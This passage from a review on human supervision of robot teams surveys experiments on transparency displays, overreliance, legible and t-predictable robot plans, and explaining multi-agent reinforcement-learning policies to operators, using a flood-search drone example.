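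The projections had no clear benefit. On the questions that all three groups could answer from their displays, average scores were 78% with the basic display, 78% with zones and 76% with projections. Workload averaged 38, 37 and 41 out of 100, and these differences were not significant. On one trust questionnaire, only the group with zones but no projections trusted the robot more at the end than at the start.

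The choice of questions may explain the lack of benefit. They were about which resources were currently in good condition, which hazard the robot had last passed through and why a resource had fallen. None were about what would happen next, so participants could not earn points for reading the projections correctly.

In a later experiment, Selkowitz and colleagues did measure how well participants predicted a robot's future state. Participants watched for threats while keeping track of the robot, and each used four displays. The simplest showed basic information, and the others successively added reasons, projections, and uncertainty. With projections, participants predicted the robot's future state better than with either simpler display, and understood its reasoning better than with the display that added only reasons. They also trusted the robot more and reported no extra workload. Adding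 uncertainty improved none of these results.

Showing uncertainty added nothing for people monitoring the squad robot, but in both IMPACT experiments people performed best when the display included it. This may be because someone choosing between plans can reject one over a doubt about fog, while someone only watching the robot has no decision to change. The findings on trust also conflict. According to Bhaskara, trust in Mercado's experiment rose only when the display included uncertainty. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) reports from two studies that trust grew with transparency up to a point, and that uncertainty did not raise it further.

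### Mixed results across 17 experiments

The most systematic survey of this research is by van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*. From 1,575 articles they selected 17 experimental studies in safety-critical fields, about half of them military. Overall, transparency tended to help, but the benefit depended on what people had to do:

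- People who responded to a machine's proposals generally judged them more accurately, with no increase in workload. Some took longer to respond, some were quicker and some showed no change.
- People who supervised a machine and could intervene tended to perform better, with equal or lower workload, though there were exceptions.
- For people who only monitored a machine, the results were unclear, partly because few of these studies measured performance.

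Situation awareness improved in some of the nine studies that measured it but not in others. In one study, it improved when measured with factual questions about the situation but not when people rated their own awareness.

Most participants were students or members of the public, and samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. The few studies of professionals are therefore valuable, especially one by Skraaning and Jamieson with licensed nuclear plant operators. When the automation controlled individual components and the displays showed its activity beside them, operators had a lower workload and responded faster. When one automated system ran the whole plant and its activity was shown on separate displays, the extra information brought no benefit, and operators detected fewer abnormal events. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the operators may have struggled to watch the plant and the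 automation at once. Operators of robot teams may face the same problem, because they also have to watch both the machines and their surroundings.

All 17 studies added information cumulatively, so participants who saw projections also saw the machine's state and, in the SAT studies, its reasons. If performance improved at the third level, the projections might have helped on their own, or only together with the reasons, or because participants had more information to check. An experiment to separate these explanations would need four groups, shown neither reasons nor projections, only reasons, only projections, or both. The group shown only projections would also test the 2014 report's claim that a hurried operator may need no reasons. The evidence so far supports fuller displays more strongly than it supports projections themselves.

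### Advice that people can check

Researchers at the University of Western Australia have since run larger experiments on a single task, in which a participant picks the better of two unmanned vehicles for a mission. The vehicles differ in travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect them, and each mission gives these factors different weights. Conditions such as rain or a thunderstorm change the figures. A program called the Recommender proposes one vehicle, but sometimes leaves out a condition or miscalculates its effect.

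In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023) gave 193 people 120 missions each. Half saw the Recommender's final score for each vehicle on each factor. The others also saw which conditions it had included and how much it had added or subtracted for each. Suppose a storm adds 14 minutes to a journey but the Recommender adds only 10. Participants with the simpler display see only a slightly low total, while those with the detailed one see "10" beside the storm symbol and can compare it with the "14" on the map.

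| Average result | Final scores only | Scores and calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct advice and judged its information correctly | 88% | 94% |
| Time for a correct decision | 18.0 seconds | 13.5 seconds |
| Workload, out of 100 | 57.6 | 53.0 |
| Usability, out of 100 | 60.3 | 64.8 |

All four differences were significant. The detailed display helped most when the Recommender was right in only 65% of missions. With the simpler display, people with this unreliable version used its good advice less accurately than people with a version that was right 90% of the time, but this difference disappeared with the detailed display.

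The detailed display did not help people reject bad advice. Those who used it rejected 76% of the bad advice from the unreliable version of the program but only 65% from the reliable version, possibly because they checked the reliable version less carefully.

Gegoff and colleagues describe the additional information as projected impact, which belongs to the third level of the SAT model. But operators may have used it mainly to spot the Recommender's mistakes, so the gain could have come from checking calculations rather than from anticipating what would happen. The same team's later experiments have this problem too, and they compare displays that differ even more, one of which shows little more than how the Recommender weighted each factor.

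### Confidence labels and details on request

A machine can also show how likely its advice is to be right. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, tested this with 131 students and a Recommender that was right 75% of the time. About half the students saw a label with each recommendation. "Highly confident" meant the advice had a 90% chance of being right, and "somewhat confident" meant 60%. The labels were accurate, and the researchers explained them beforehand.

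The students used the labels, but the labels didn't improve their decisions overall. When the label was "highly confident", they accepted more of the good advice (91%, against 87% for "somewhat confident") but rejected less of the bad advice (64%, against 74%). They agreed more often but didn't get better at spotting errors. The researchers had hoped that a less confident label would prompt people to study the detailed display more closely, but found no sign that it made the details more useful.

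In an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, pilots received advice from a system about ice forming on their aircraft. Those who saw updated information about the system's confidence in its advice were less inclined to follow bad advice than those who knew only its overall reliability. However, many of them always rejected low-confidence advice, even when it was right.

Another idea is to let operators ask for details, since people might pay more attention to information they have chosen to see. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) tested this in two experiments, with 73 and 88 students. In one condition, participants chose between the simple and detailed displays for each mission, while in the others the researchers chose for them.

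Participants chose the detailed display for only 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, even though it added no waiting time and little clutter. In the second experiment, 24% of them never chose it. Participants tended to want it for missions they considered difficult, but a larger financial penalty for mistakes made no difference. Their decisions were no more accurate when they had the choice than when they always had the detailed display, or even the simple one. In the first experiment, having the choice also came with a higher workload.

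Letting people choose when to see details may still suit professionals, who may be better judges of when they need help. The students were still improving at the task when the experiments ended. In an earlier study by other researchers, participants who could request details did so in 68% of trials. They decided faster than people who had to step through all the information, and about as accurately. Giving people the choice may therefore save time compared with making them read everything.

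The detailed display did not significantly improve people's overall ability to tell good advice from bad in either of the 2025 experiments, so the team combined both with four of its earlier experiments. Across all six, it improved that ability, sped up correct decisions, lowered workload and raised trust. It did not increase the share of bad advice that people rejected, and it made them more inclined to agree with the advice.

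### Overreliance

These results raise the worry that a detailed, professional-looking forecast persuades people more than it informs them. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no decisions, helps to separate the two effects. Let *H* be the share of good advice that people accept and *F* the share of bad advice that they accept. Then

*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)  and  *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

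where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher *d′* means that people are better at telling good advice from bad. A *c* below zero means that they lean towards agreeing. In the 2024 experiment, the detailed display raised *d′* from 1.81 to 2.15 and moved *c* from −0.25 to −0.39, so it both informed people and made them more agreeable. Over 100 missions, this amounted to about four more correct choices.

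Leaning towards agreement is sensible when most advice is good. If both kinds of mistake are equally serious, the value of *c* that produces the most correct choices is the natural logarithm of the ratio of bad advice to good, divided by *d′*. With one bad piece of advice for every three good ones and a *d′* of 2.15, this is about −0.51. The students averaged −0.39, so by this standard they did not agree quite often enough.

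But the standard depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If accepting bad advice is more than about 1.3 times as harmful as rejecting good advice, the same students agreed too readily. Sending the only rescue boat away from an unsearched street may do far more harm than checking a street twice. For decisions like this, designers should check how often people accept a bad plan, as well as whether a display improves average accuracy.

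More transparency can also make people worse at detecting errors. Tatasciore and colleagues cite an experiment on unmanned vehicles in which it made participants reject bad advice less often and become worse at telling good advice from bad. One remedy is to show a forecast's inputs next to facts that people can check them against, as in the storm example. The operator still has to look at both, and the experiments with reliable advice suggest that people look less as a machine's track record improves.

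### Clutter

Extra information can undo the benefit of information already given. In an experiment by Wright and colleagues, participants guided a convoy while a program called RoboLeader suggested route changes. When RoboLeader gave a reason, such as "dense fog ahead", participants were less likely to accept suggestions uncritically and chose better routes. When it also gave the age of the information, such as "1 hour", performance was about as poor as with no reason.

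Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity. An hour-old report of fog could mean that the fog has since cleared or thickened, and participants had no way to tell which. Displays should still show the age of a report, which would have helped the operator in the flood search, but the software should also work out what the age implies. "Last report 7 minutes ago; may have left Mill Street" is more useful than "7 minutes" because the operator can see which assumption is no longer safe.

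How information is presented also matters. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that their detailed display sped people up because it used symbols and bar charts, whereas earlier displays that slowed people down had relied on text. In the nuclear plant experiments, information helped when it appeared beside the component it described, but not when it was on a separate screen. This suggests that a robot team's forecasts should be drawn on the map the operator already watches. The software can also leave routine forecasts in the background and highlight those that could change a decision. In the flood search, the operator needs to know if drone 3 will have to turn back before it finishes the street, but doesn't need a running estimate of its battery.

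## Choosing plans that people can predict

Every forecast on a display takes some of the operator's attention, and it goes out of date when the robot stops reporting. A robot can reduce both problems by choosing a plan whose beginning makes the rest easy to guess. Suppose drone 3 is searching five parallel streets. It has finished the northernmost and is starting on the next one south. Even if the radio then fails, the operator can guess the order of the other three.

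### Predictable and legible movement

*Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguished two properties that people had often treated as one. A robot's movement is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the robot's goal would expect. The movement is legible if an observer who doesn't know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently from the start of the movement. "Predictable" is narrower here than in research on teams, where it covers a teammate's actions in general.

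Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, give a formula for each property. Both use a cost *C*, which stands for whatever the observer thinks the robot is trying to keep low, such as the length of its path. The first formula is

predictability = exp(−*C*)

where exp(*x*) means *e* to the power *x*. The cheapest path is therefore the most predictable, and each extra unit of cost divides the score by about 2.7. The second is

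legibility = ∫ P(*G* | path up to time *t*) *f*(*t*) d*t* ÷ ∫ *f*(*t*) d*t*

where *G* is the robot's true goal and *f*(*t*) is a weight that shrinks over time, for example the time left until the robot arrives. Legibility is thus the average probability that the observer gives to the true goal, with the early moments counting most.

The model estimates this probability by comparing the detour each possible goal would imply. A goal's detour is the cost so far plus the lowest cost of reaching the goal from the robot's present position, minus the lowest cost of reaching it from the start. If all goals seemed equally likely beforehand, each goal's probability is proportional to exp(−detour).

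The two properties conflict when possible goals are close together. Suppose drone 3 is flying north to a school, and a church stands 600 metres west of the school. The drone starts 1 kilometre south of the midpoint between the two buildings. It can fly straight to the school, or veer east until it is due south of the school and then fly north. The table compares the two routes when the drone is a third of the way north, with each 100 metres counted as one unit of cost.

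| | Straight to the school | Veering east first |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the whole route | 1,044 m | 1,115 m |
| Detour if the goal is the school | 0 m | 71 m |
| Detour if the goal is the church | 81 m | 301 m |
| Probability of the school | 69% | 91% |

Veering east makes the route 7% longer but makes the drone's goal much clearer. This more legible route is also less predictable than the straight one. An operator who already knew that the drone was going to the school would consider it only about half as likely, because exp(−0.71) is 0.49.

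The most efficient path often already makes the robot's goal clear. *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026) gives the example of a corridor, where the efficient path to one end cannot be mistaken for a path to the other. Designers of drone displays can therefore limit exaggerated movements to places where the likely goals lie in roughly the same direction.

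### How much exaggeration helps

Dragan and Srinivasa recruited 432 people online to test the distinction. Participants watched videos of a moving dot, a two-armed robot called HERB or a human hand reaching for one of two objects. Those who knew the goal drew the path they expected and then rated how well the actual path matched it. Direct paths scored 0.8 points higher than exaggerated ones on a seven-point scale. Other participants stopped the video once they thought they knew the goal. They stopped it sooner and identified the goal more accurately when the path was exaggerated. Both effects were small.

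HERB was an exception, because people did not find its direct path more predictable. The researchers asked five more people how they expected HERB to move and got five different answers. One person thought its hand would knock over the other object, and another expected it to move one joint at a time. The formula for predictability requires the cost function that the observer has in mind, and every observer may have a different one for an unfamiliar robot.

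Another weakness of the legibility formula is that it can reward ever larger exaggerations. In a further experiment with 297 people, Dragan and Srinivasa set seven limits on how inefficient the dot's path could be. Legibility rose as they relaxed the limit to 40 and then levelled off. They then showed 90 people the first half of a path. Those who saw the path with a limit of 40 were more confident of the right goal than those who saw the direct path or one with a limit of 320. At 320, people were also more inclined to think that the dot was heading for neither goal. The model cannot represent that suspicion because it includes only the goals on its list.

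### Predicting the rest of a plan

Legibility doesn't help an operator who already knows the goal. The operator may know that drone 3 has to search five streets, but not in which order. Fisac, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Plans that Predict Themselves*, addressed this case with t-predictability. It is the probability that an observer who knows the goal and has seen the first *t* actions correctly infers the rest:

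P*t* = P(remaining actions | start, goal, first *t* actions)

A legible robot has a fixed goal and chooses a movement that reveals it. A t-predictable robot chooses the beginning and ending of its plan together, so that the ending is easy to guess and the beginning reveals it.

To calculate this probability, Fisac and colleagues assume a noisily rational observer, who expects the robot to choose cheap plans most of the time but not always. The calculation has four steps:

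1. The observer gives each complete plan a probability proportional to exp(−*β* × cost). The number *β* sets how strongly the observer expects efficiency. At *β* = 0 all plans seem equally likely, and as *β* grows the observer becomes certain that the robot will take the cheapest.
2. After *t* actions, the observer rules out every plan that began differently. The probability of the actual ending is the probability of the robot's whole plan divided by the total for all plans that share its beginning.
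3. The cost of a plan is the cost of its beginning plus the cost of its ending. All the remaining candidates share the same beginning, so its cost cancels out:

   P*t* = exp(−*β* × cost of the actual ending) ÷ sum of exp(−*β* × cost) over all possible endings

4. The planner calculates P*t* for each plan that achieves the goal and picks the plan with the highest value.

When *t* is 0, the planner compares every plan with the same alternatives, so a 0-predictable robot picks the most efficient plan, as an ordinary efficient robot would.

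Suppose drone 3 has two equally efficient first moves. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that each move leaves only three possible orders for the remaining streets and that *β* is 1.

| | First move A | First move B |
|---|---|---|
| Costs of the remaining orders | 10, 10.2, 10.5 | 11, 14, 15 |
| Likelihoods relative to the cheapest | 1, 0.82, 0.61 | 1, 0.05, 0.02 |
| Probability of the cheapest order | 1 ÷ 2.43 = 0.41 | 1 ÷ 1.07 = 0.94 |

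An efficient planner would choose A, while a 1-predictable planner would choose B, which takes one extra unit but raises the operator's chance of guessing the rest of the plan from 41% to 94%.

The size of the gain depends on *β*. If *β* were 0.2, the same two moves would give probabilities of 0.35 and 0.50, because an operator who expects little efficiency learns little from the difference between 11 and 14. *β* also depends on the units, so a value estimated with distances in metres is wrong for distances in kilometres. Fisac and colleagues expect *β* to fall as tasks get harder, and suggest estimating it from people's guesses.

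Real tasks have many more endings. Ten streets can be searched in 3.6 million orders, and the planner would have to add up the endings for every possible beginning. Inefficient endings contribute almost nothing to the sum, so Fisac and colleagues include only the few most efficient ones. In 270 random layouts, this shortcut picked the same plan as the full calculation in 242 cases when *t* was 1 and 263 when *t* was 2. Where the plans differed, the shortcut's choice achieved 99% of the best possible t-predictability on average.

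### Tests with people

In an online experiment by Fisac and colleagues, participants predicted the order in which a robot would visit five or six targets on a map. They saw the robot visit none, one or two of the targets, depending on their group, and then clicked on the rest in the order they expected. Each person worked with three robots, which were 0-, 1- and 2-predictable. The researchers analyzed data from 200 people after excluding 42 who had failed attention checks.

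People guessed most accurately when the number of targets they had seen matched the robot's *t*, although the 2-predictable robot's advantage over the 1-predictable one was not statistically significant. The model also predicted which layouts people would find hard, with a correlation of 0.87 between its probabilities and people's actual accuracy. This is good evidence for modelling the observer as noisily rational, at least when the robot is only minimizing distance and people have practised finding short routes, as these participants had.

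The experiment probably overstates how much an operator would gain in everyday use. The researchers discarded layouts in which two or more of the planners produced the same order, then picked the remaining layouts for which the model predicted the largest gains.

A second study used physical robots and a fairer mix of layouts, including some in which online participants had guessed better with the efficient robot. Fourteen people steered a toy robot with a smartphone while an autonomous robot drove to five power sources projected on the floor. They had to reach the third, fourth and fifth sources before it did and jam the sensors there, so a wrong guess about the order of its visits could make them fail the mission. Each person completed four missions with an efficient robot and four with a 1-predictable one.

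With the 1-predictable robot, people completed more missions and anticipated its order more accurately, and 12 of the 14 preferred it. The sample was small, but the study shows that people could act on their predictions while steering another robot. Knowing the order of a drone's visits has little value to an operator who only needs all five streets searched by dusk, so the study's task is less like that operator's work.

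### Why people disliked some opening moves

Online participants who saw the robots visit two targets often disliked the 2-predictable robot, even though they guessed its remaining targets at least as well as the other robots'. Some found it easy to predict, but others called it "misleading" or complained of its "weird starting points". Overall, these participants showed no clear preference between it and the 1-predictable robot.

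The formula explains the strange starts. The cost of the first *t* actions cancels out, so a planner that maximises t-predictability alone is not penalised for wasting them. With *t* = 2, the robot can cross the map and back if that leaves an obvious ending. The observer has to watch both moves before they make sense, and until then may conclude that the robot is faulty. People who had to guess after seeing fewer than two targets were even more critical, since they saw the odd beginning but had to guess before the ending became clear.

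Fisac and colleagues therefore expect a weighted combination of several values of *t* to work best, though they did not test one. For a robot team, the weights could reflect how much the operator is likely to have seen. An operator who glances at drone 3 after its first street needs a high P1, while one who has not looked yet needs a high P0.

A larger *t* also delays the benefit. With five streets, 24 possible orders remain after the first street and six after the second, so the guess gets easier but there is less left to predict. If a designer must choose a single value, the evidence favours *t* = 1, because the 1-predictable robot did best when people had seen one target and nearly as well as the 2-predictable robot when they had seen two.

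### The cost of being predictable

Predictable plans can take longer or use more energy. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (2026) describes earlier work in which a planner could increase legibility without limit if it accepted ever higher costs, so a designer nearly always has to balance the two. One way is to have the planner maximise

ln P*t* − *λ* × total cost

where *λ* is the price of a unit of cost. In the example with first moves A and B, B raises ln P1 by 0.82 and costs one more unit, so the planner chooses B only if *λ* is below 0.82. A drone with a full battery could use a low price, and one that might not get home a high price.

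Predictability also reduces a robot's ability to adapt. In the example, move B makes the ending obvious because the alternatives are bad. If floodwater blocks the planned order, a drone that made move A can switch to one with a total of 10.2, which is 0.2 more than planned. A drone that made move B has to switch to one with a total of 14, which is 3 more than planned. Fisac and colleagues point out a similar effect in movement. Given two passages, a t-predictable robot would take the narrower because it leaves fewer ways to continue, but the robot would then have less room to get around an obstacle.

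This is a more specific form of the trade-off between adaptability and predictability that Klein and colleagues described. It suggests using t-predictability where plans rarely change. Drone 3 diverts to any heat signal that could be a person, and when it does, an operator who was 94% sure of its next street would be wrong. The 94% assumes that the drone finishes its plan, so the software should multiply it by the chance that the drone doesn't divert. If the chance of a diversion is one in five, the operator's real chance of being right is about 75%.

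*Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends that a robot's movements and fallback behaviour become more predictable as its uncertainty grows. For instance, a drone that loses its link could always climb and hover for a minute before doing anything else. A simple rule like this helps the operator when other predictions are least reliable.

A robot can also conform too closely to what others expect. *Predictability Awareness for Efficient and Robust Multi-Agent Coordination* (Chiva Gil, Mustafa and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation in which an observer believed with 70% probability that a robot was going to point A, when its goal was B. The robot's planner added a penalty for surprising the observer. With a moderate penalty, the robot eased towards B and the observer's belief gradually changed, but with a very large one, the robot kept doing what the observer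 expected, which strengthened the mistaken belief, and it never reached B. Explicable planning also chooses plans close to what people expect, so it has to avoid the same problem.

### From one robot to a team

The formula for t-predictability applies to any number of robots, since a plan could list the actions of all four drones. But the number of possible plans grows quickly. One drone can search five streets in 120 orders, while four drones can divide up and order 12 streets in about 218 billion ways. It is also doubtful that an operator weighs joint plans as the model assumes. Predicting each drone separately is simpler, but the chance of at least one error grows with each drone, as it does with displayed forecasts. If the guesses are independent, an operator with a 94% chance of predicting each drone's order correctly has about a 78% chance of getting all four right. If the chance for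 each drone is 41%, the chance of getting all four right is about 3%.

A shared convention may do more for a team than optimising each plan. If every drone keeps to its own block of streets and works from north to south, the operator has one rule to remember. Chiva Gil and colleagues found that robots can settle on something similar without explicit instructions. Each simulated robot predicted the others' movements, used the same model to work out what they expected of it, and minimised

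usual cost + *λ* × difference between its plan and that expectation

They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which quantifies how far one probability distribution departs from another. In one test, robots at the corners of a square had to swap places with the robot opposite, which works well only if they all pass on the same side. The penalty reduced the average change in a robot's plan from one moment to the next by about three quarters. In traffic simulations, robots without the penalty got stuck in 30% of runs at a junction and 73% of runs where two lanes merged, while robots with the penalty never got stuck.

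Steadier plans would also help an operator, because a displayed route would stay correct for longer. In the traffic simulations, however, the robots' plans changed more with the penalty than without it, partly because the prediction model did not follow the shape of the road. The method also assumes that the robots can estimate each other's expectations, usually by sharing a prediction model. An operator has no such model, and no people took part in these tests.

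*Teammates, Am I Clear?* (Faria, Melo and Paiva, 2025) tested legible movement in simulated teams of two. Both teammates were needed to pick up each item, but only the leader knew which item was next, so the follower had to infer it from the leader's movements. The leader took efficient routes in one condition, and in the other it moved in ways that distinguished its target from the remaining items, such as keeping well away from items it did not want.

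With the legible leader, the follower identified the next item up to one step sooner on small grids and about 8 to 17 steps sooner on large ones. The teams finished significantly faster on five of the seven grid sizes and about equally fast on the other two. So a detour by one robot can save the team time if it stops another from setting off the wrong way. The follower was software that used a probability model to infer the leader's target, so the size of these gains may differ with human followers.

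In *Toward the Legibility of Multi-robot Systems*, Capelli, Santos and Sabattini (2024) call a group of robots legible if an observer can tell from its movement alone where it is going and how its members are coordinating. Their participants stood among simulated robots in virtual reality and could distinguish groups that were gathering at a point, holding a formation or spreading out to cover an area. An operator can tell from such movement what kind of task the group is doing, but not which robot will do what or, judging by Walker's swarm experiments, exactly where the group will end up.

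These studies do not directly test the situation in the flood search. Fisac and colleagues tested people's predictions of a single robot's task plan, while the later team studies tested software observers or asked people to recognise group movements. In a direct test, one operator would predict the remaining tasks of several robots, some with efficient plans and some with t-predictable ones, and new tasks would interrupt the robots.

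### When the observer is an adversary

Anyone who can see a robot can use the same clues as its operator to predict what it will do. If a security patrol always checks the doors in the same order, an intruder can work out when each door will be unwatched. In such settings, a planner may instead choose plans that are hard to predict. In an example from *Entropy Maximization for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2021), a robot crosses a four-room building by either of two routes with equal probability, so an onlooker cannot know in advance which room it will pass through.

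Faria and colleagues also simulated two hunters chasing seven prey. On the smallest grid, hunters with a legible leader caught all the prey in about 90 steps, compared with 113 for hunters with an efficient leader. On larger grids there was no difference, and the researchers suggest that the leader's signalling gave the prey time to cluster. The prey moved as far from the hunters as possible but could not read the signals, so the simulation shows the drawback of a slower chase but not how much an opponent could gain by inferring the hunters' plans.

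Friendly and hostile observers may watch a robot at the same time. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues, 2026) presents a planner that accounts for which part of a route each observer can see. It is meant to make the robot's goal clear to friendly observers and unclear to hostile ones. This is hardest where both can see the same stretch, because a movement that misleads an adversary there may also mislead the operator. In that case, the robot can send its plan to the operator over an encrypted link, so its movements need not reveal its goal.

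## Answering questions about what the robots will do next

An operator who can't predict a drone's next move from its flight or from a display can ask the software about it. The software has to base its answer on whatever controls the drone, which may be an explicit plan, a state machine or a policy learned by trial and error in simulation (reinforcement learning). Nobody wrote the rules of a learned policy, so the software may have nothing to look up.

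The table shows how software can answer each kind of question in the flood search.

| Question | Explicit plan | State machine | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What will drone 3 do next? | Read the next step | Follow the paths out of its current state | Enter its current state into the policy |
| When will it reach Quay Street? | Add up the times of the steps before it | Simulate the events that trigger each change | Run the policy forward many times and record the arrival times |
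| Under what conditions will it turn back? | Look up the conditions attached to that step, if any | Read the triggers on the paths to "returning" | Find the states in which it turns back and describe what they have in common |
| Which drones will inspect the bridge together? | Find the drones that share the step | Combine the state machines and look for states in which drones share the task | Run all the policies together and record who shares the task |

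The answer to a question such as "When will drone 3 reach Quay Street?" can depend on whether the software uses a plan, a state machine or a learned policy. If the drone has six minutes left on Mill Street and a one-minute flight to Quay Street, the plan gives an arrival time of seven minutes from now. The state machine also includes the possibility that the drone will divert to a heat signal. If a signal has a 5% chance of appearing in any minute, the drone has a 0.95⁶, or about 74%, chance of finishing Mill Street without interruption. With a learned policy, the software might run 100 simulations and find that the drone arrives within ten minutes in 83 of them. The sampling error on this 83% estimate is about four percentage points, and any mistakes in the simulator add to it.

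Unlike answers to what-if queries, all these answers assume that the drones keep their present plan or policy.

### When does the robot do that?

The third row of the table is the hardest for a learned policy. Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, developed a method that works for hand-written rules as well as for policies learned by neural networks:

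1. A designer lists yes-or-no features that people understand, such as "battery low".
2. The software separates the states in which the robot takes the action from those in which it doesn't.
3. It looks for the shortest logical expression that covers the first group and excludes the second.
4. It turns the expression into a sentence with a template.

Suppose the operator asks when drone 3 turns towards the river, and the features are "battery low", "link lost" and "heat signal detected". Of the eight possible combinations, the drone turns in all four with a low battery, and in one other, where it has lost its link and detected no heat signal. The software merges any two of these five combinations that differ in a single feature, since that feature makes no difference to the action. The four low-battery combinations merge into "battery low". The fifth merges with its low-battery counterpart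 to give "link lost and no heat signal". The answer is that drone 3 turns towards the river when its battery is low, or when it has lost its link and detected no heat signal.

This merging procedure is the Quine–McCluskey algorithm. In the worst case, each extra feature roughly triples the work, so designers have a reason to keep the list short. But leaving out a relevant feature can make a correct answer impossible. If the drone also turns back in high wind and "high wind" isn't on the list, two states with the same listed features can lead to different actions, and no expression using those features will separate them.

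### Explaining a whole team's policy

Each robot has its own features, so the number of features grows with the size of the team. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022) adapted the method to teams in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Their software runs the trained robots in simulation, describes each moment by its features and counts how often the team moves from one combination of features to another. In one example, where a drone and two ground robots had to rescue a victim, remove an obstacle and fight a fire, this produced a simplified model with 63 states and 577 transitions.

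When Boggess and colleagues applied the original method directly, it produced the answer that the drone rescues the victim when the drone detects the victim and one ground robot does not detect the fire or does not detect the obstacle. The fire and the obstacle are irrelevant, and the answer omits that a ground robot has to help. They therefore added a filter that ignores every robot and feature except those a designer has specified as relevant to each task. The filtered method answered every test question within seconds, for teams of up to 19 robots, while the unfiltered one ran for an hour without an answer for several of the larger teams.

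In a study, 116 people correctly answered 5.2 out of 6 questions about the robots' behaviour with the filtered explanations and 2.3 with the unfiltered ones. But the improvement depends on how well the designer knows the task. If the designer of the flood search forgets that drone 3 needs a relay, the software's answers will leave out the relay too.

An operator may also want an overview before asking anything specific. Boggess and colleagues generate one from the most probable path through the simplified model. A path's probability is the product of its transitions' probabilities, so the software gives each transition a length of −log(probability) and finds the shortest path. It then keeps only the moments when robots complete tasks. In the example, the drone and one ground robot rescue the victim, the two ground robots remove the obstacle, and then the drone fights the fire.

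Amir and Amir had earlier used video clips to summarise the behaviour of single agents. Boggess and colleagues compared a chart of the most probable path with an animation of it. Participants answered 1.8 out of 2 questions correctly with the chart and 0.9 with the animation.

Even the most probable path may be unlikely. The path in the example has eight states. If each of its seven transitions had a probability of 80%, the team would follow the whole path only 21% of the time. Without that figure, an operator could mistake the chart for a schedule. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) similarly notes that answers to specific questions describe likely paths rather than one particular run.

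### Questions about the order of tasks

Operators of a team often care about the order of events, for example whether drones 1 and 2 will search the school before drone 1 inspects the bridge. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2023), in *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries*, translate such a question into a logical formula:

P>0 [ ◇ ( *A* ∧ ◇ *B* ) ]

Here *A* is the school search by drones 1 and 2, *B* is the bridge inspection by drone 1, ∧ means "and", and ◇ means "eventually". The formula is true if there is any chance that the team does *A* and later *B*. A model checker searches the simplified model for a path that satisfies the formula.

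If the software finds a match, the answer is definitely yes, at least for the simulated robots. If not, the sequence may be impossible, or the earlier simulations may have missed it. The software therefore runs more simulations, starting from the least-sampled states that already match the beginning of the sequence. In the experiments, it ran ten, each up to 50 steps long, and then checked again. If it still finds no match, the answer is probably no.

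When the answer is no, the software looks for the first task in the sequence that fails and compares the states in which robots complete that task with all the others, much as Hayes and Shah do. It corrects the sequence and repeats the check until nothing fails. In one example, a user asks why the robots don't follow a plan in which two of them first remove an obstacle and robot I then rescues the victim alone. The software finds two reasons: the robots have to put out the fire before they can remove the obstacle, and robot I needs robot III's help with the victim. Checking a possible sequence took 0.8 to 24 seconds. Checking an impossible one took up to 127 seconds in a test with nine robots, which may be too long in an emergency.

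Boggess and colleagues tested these explanations on 88 people, who had to decide whether the robots could carry out a new plan. Participants got 3.1 out of 4 decisions right, compared with 0.6 with explanations from an adapted single-robot method. A score of 0.6 is surprisingly low, since picking "yes" or "no" at random would average 2. The single-robot method explained only the first failure and sometimes missed the need for cooperation, so it probably misled people or made them choose "not sure". The study is good evidence for explaining every failure, but a comparison with no explanation would have shown more clearly how much the new method helps.

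The formula also shows only whether the drones *could* search the school first, but most operators want to know whether they *will*. A sequence that occurs once in a thousand runs gets the same "yes" as one that occurs nearly every time. Probabilistic model checkers would give a better answer because they can calculate how likely the sequence is.

### Robots with separate policies

These methods assume that one joint policy controls the team. If each drone has its own policy and sees only its surroundings, there may be no shared clock to show which task came first. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2025) therefore records only the task order that is certain.

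Suppose drone 1 searches the school and drone 2 searches the hospital before they inspect the bridge together. The order of each drone's own tasks is known, and they share the last one, so the software can infer that both searches came before the inspection, but not which search came first. It draws a Hasse diagram, which has an arrow from one task to another only if their order is known. When the operator asks what happens after the school search, the software answers that the drones inspect the bridge and that a drone *may* also search the hospital.

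In a study with 21 people, participants predicted the robots' behaviour significantly better with these answers than with answers that combined separate descriptions of each robot. The use of "may" in these answers didn't slow participants down. In another study, with 20 people, summaries based on the diagrams raised the average score from 3.1 to 4.25 out of 6.

The results for larger teams are less encouraging. In a simulated warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, all 153 conditions in the answers to "when" questions were uncertain. Such answers reflect the uncertainty accurately, but an operator can do little with them. In a rescue simulation with nine robots, 100 runs produced 100 different diagrams, so showing the operator the most frequent one would mean picking a run at random.

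Even the tasks listed without a "may" are not guaranteed. The software puts a task on that list if it directly follows the task in question in any simulated run. If the bridge inspection follows the school search in 3 runs out of 100, the software can still answer, without qualification, that the drones inspect the bridge. Adding "in 3% of runs" would be an easy fix.

### Asking in ordinary language

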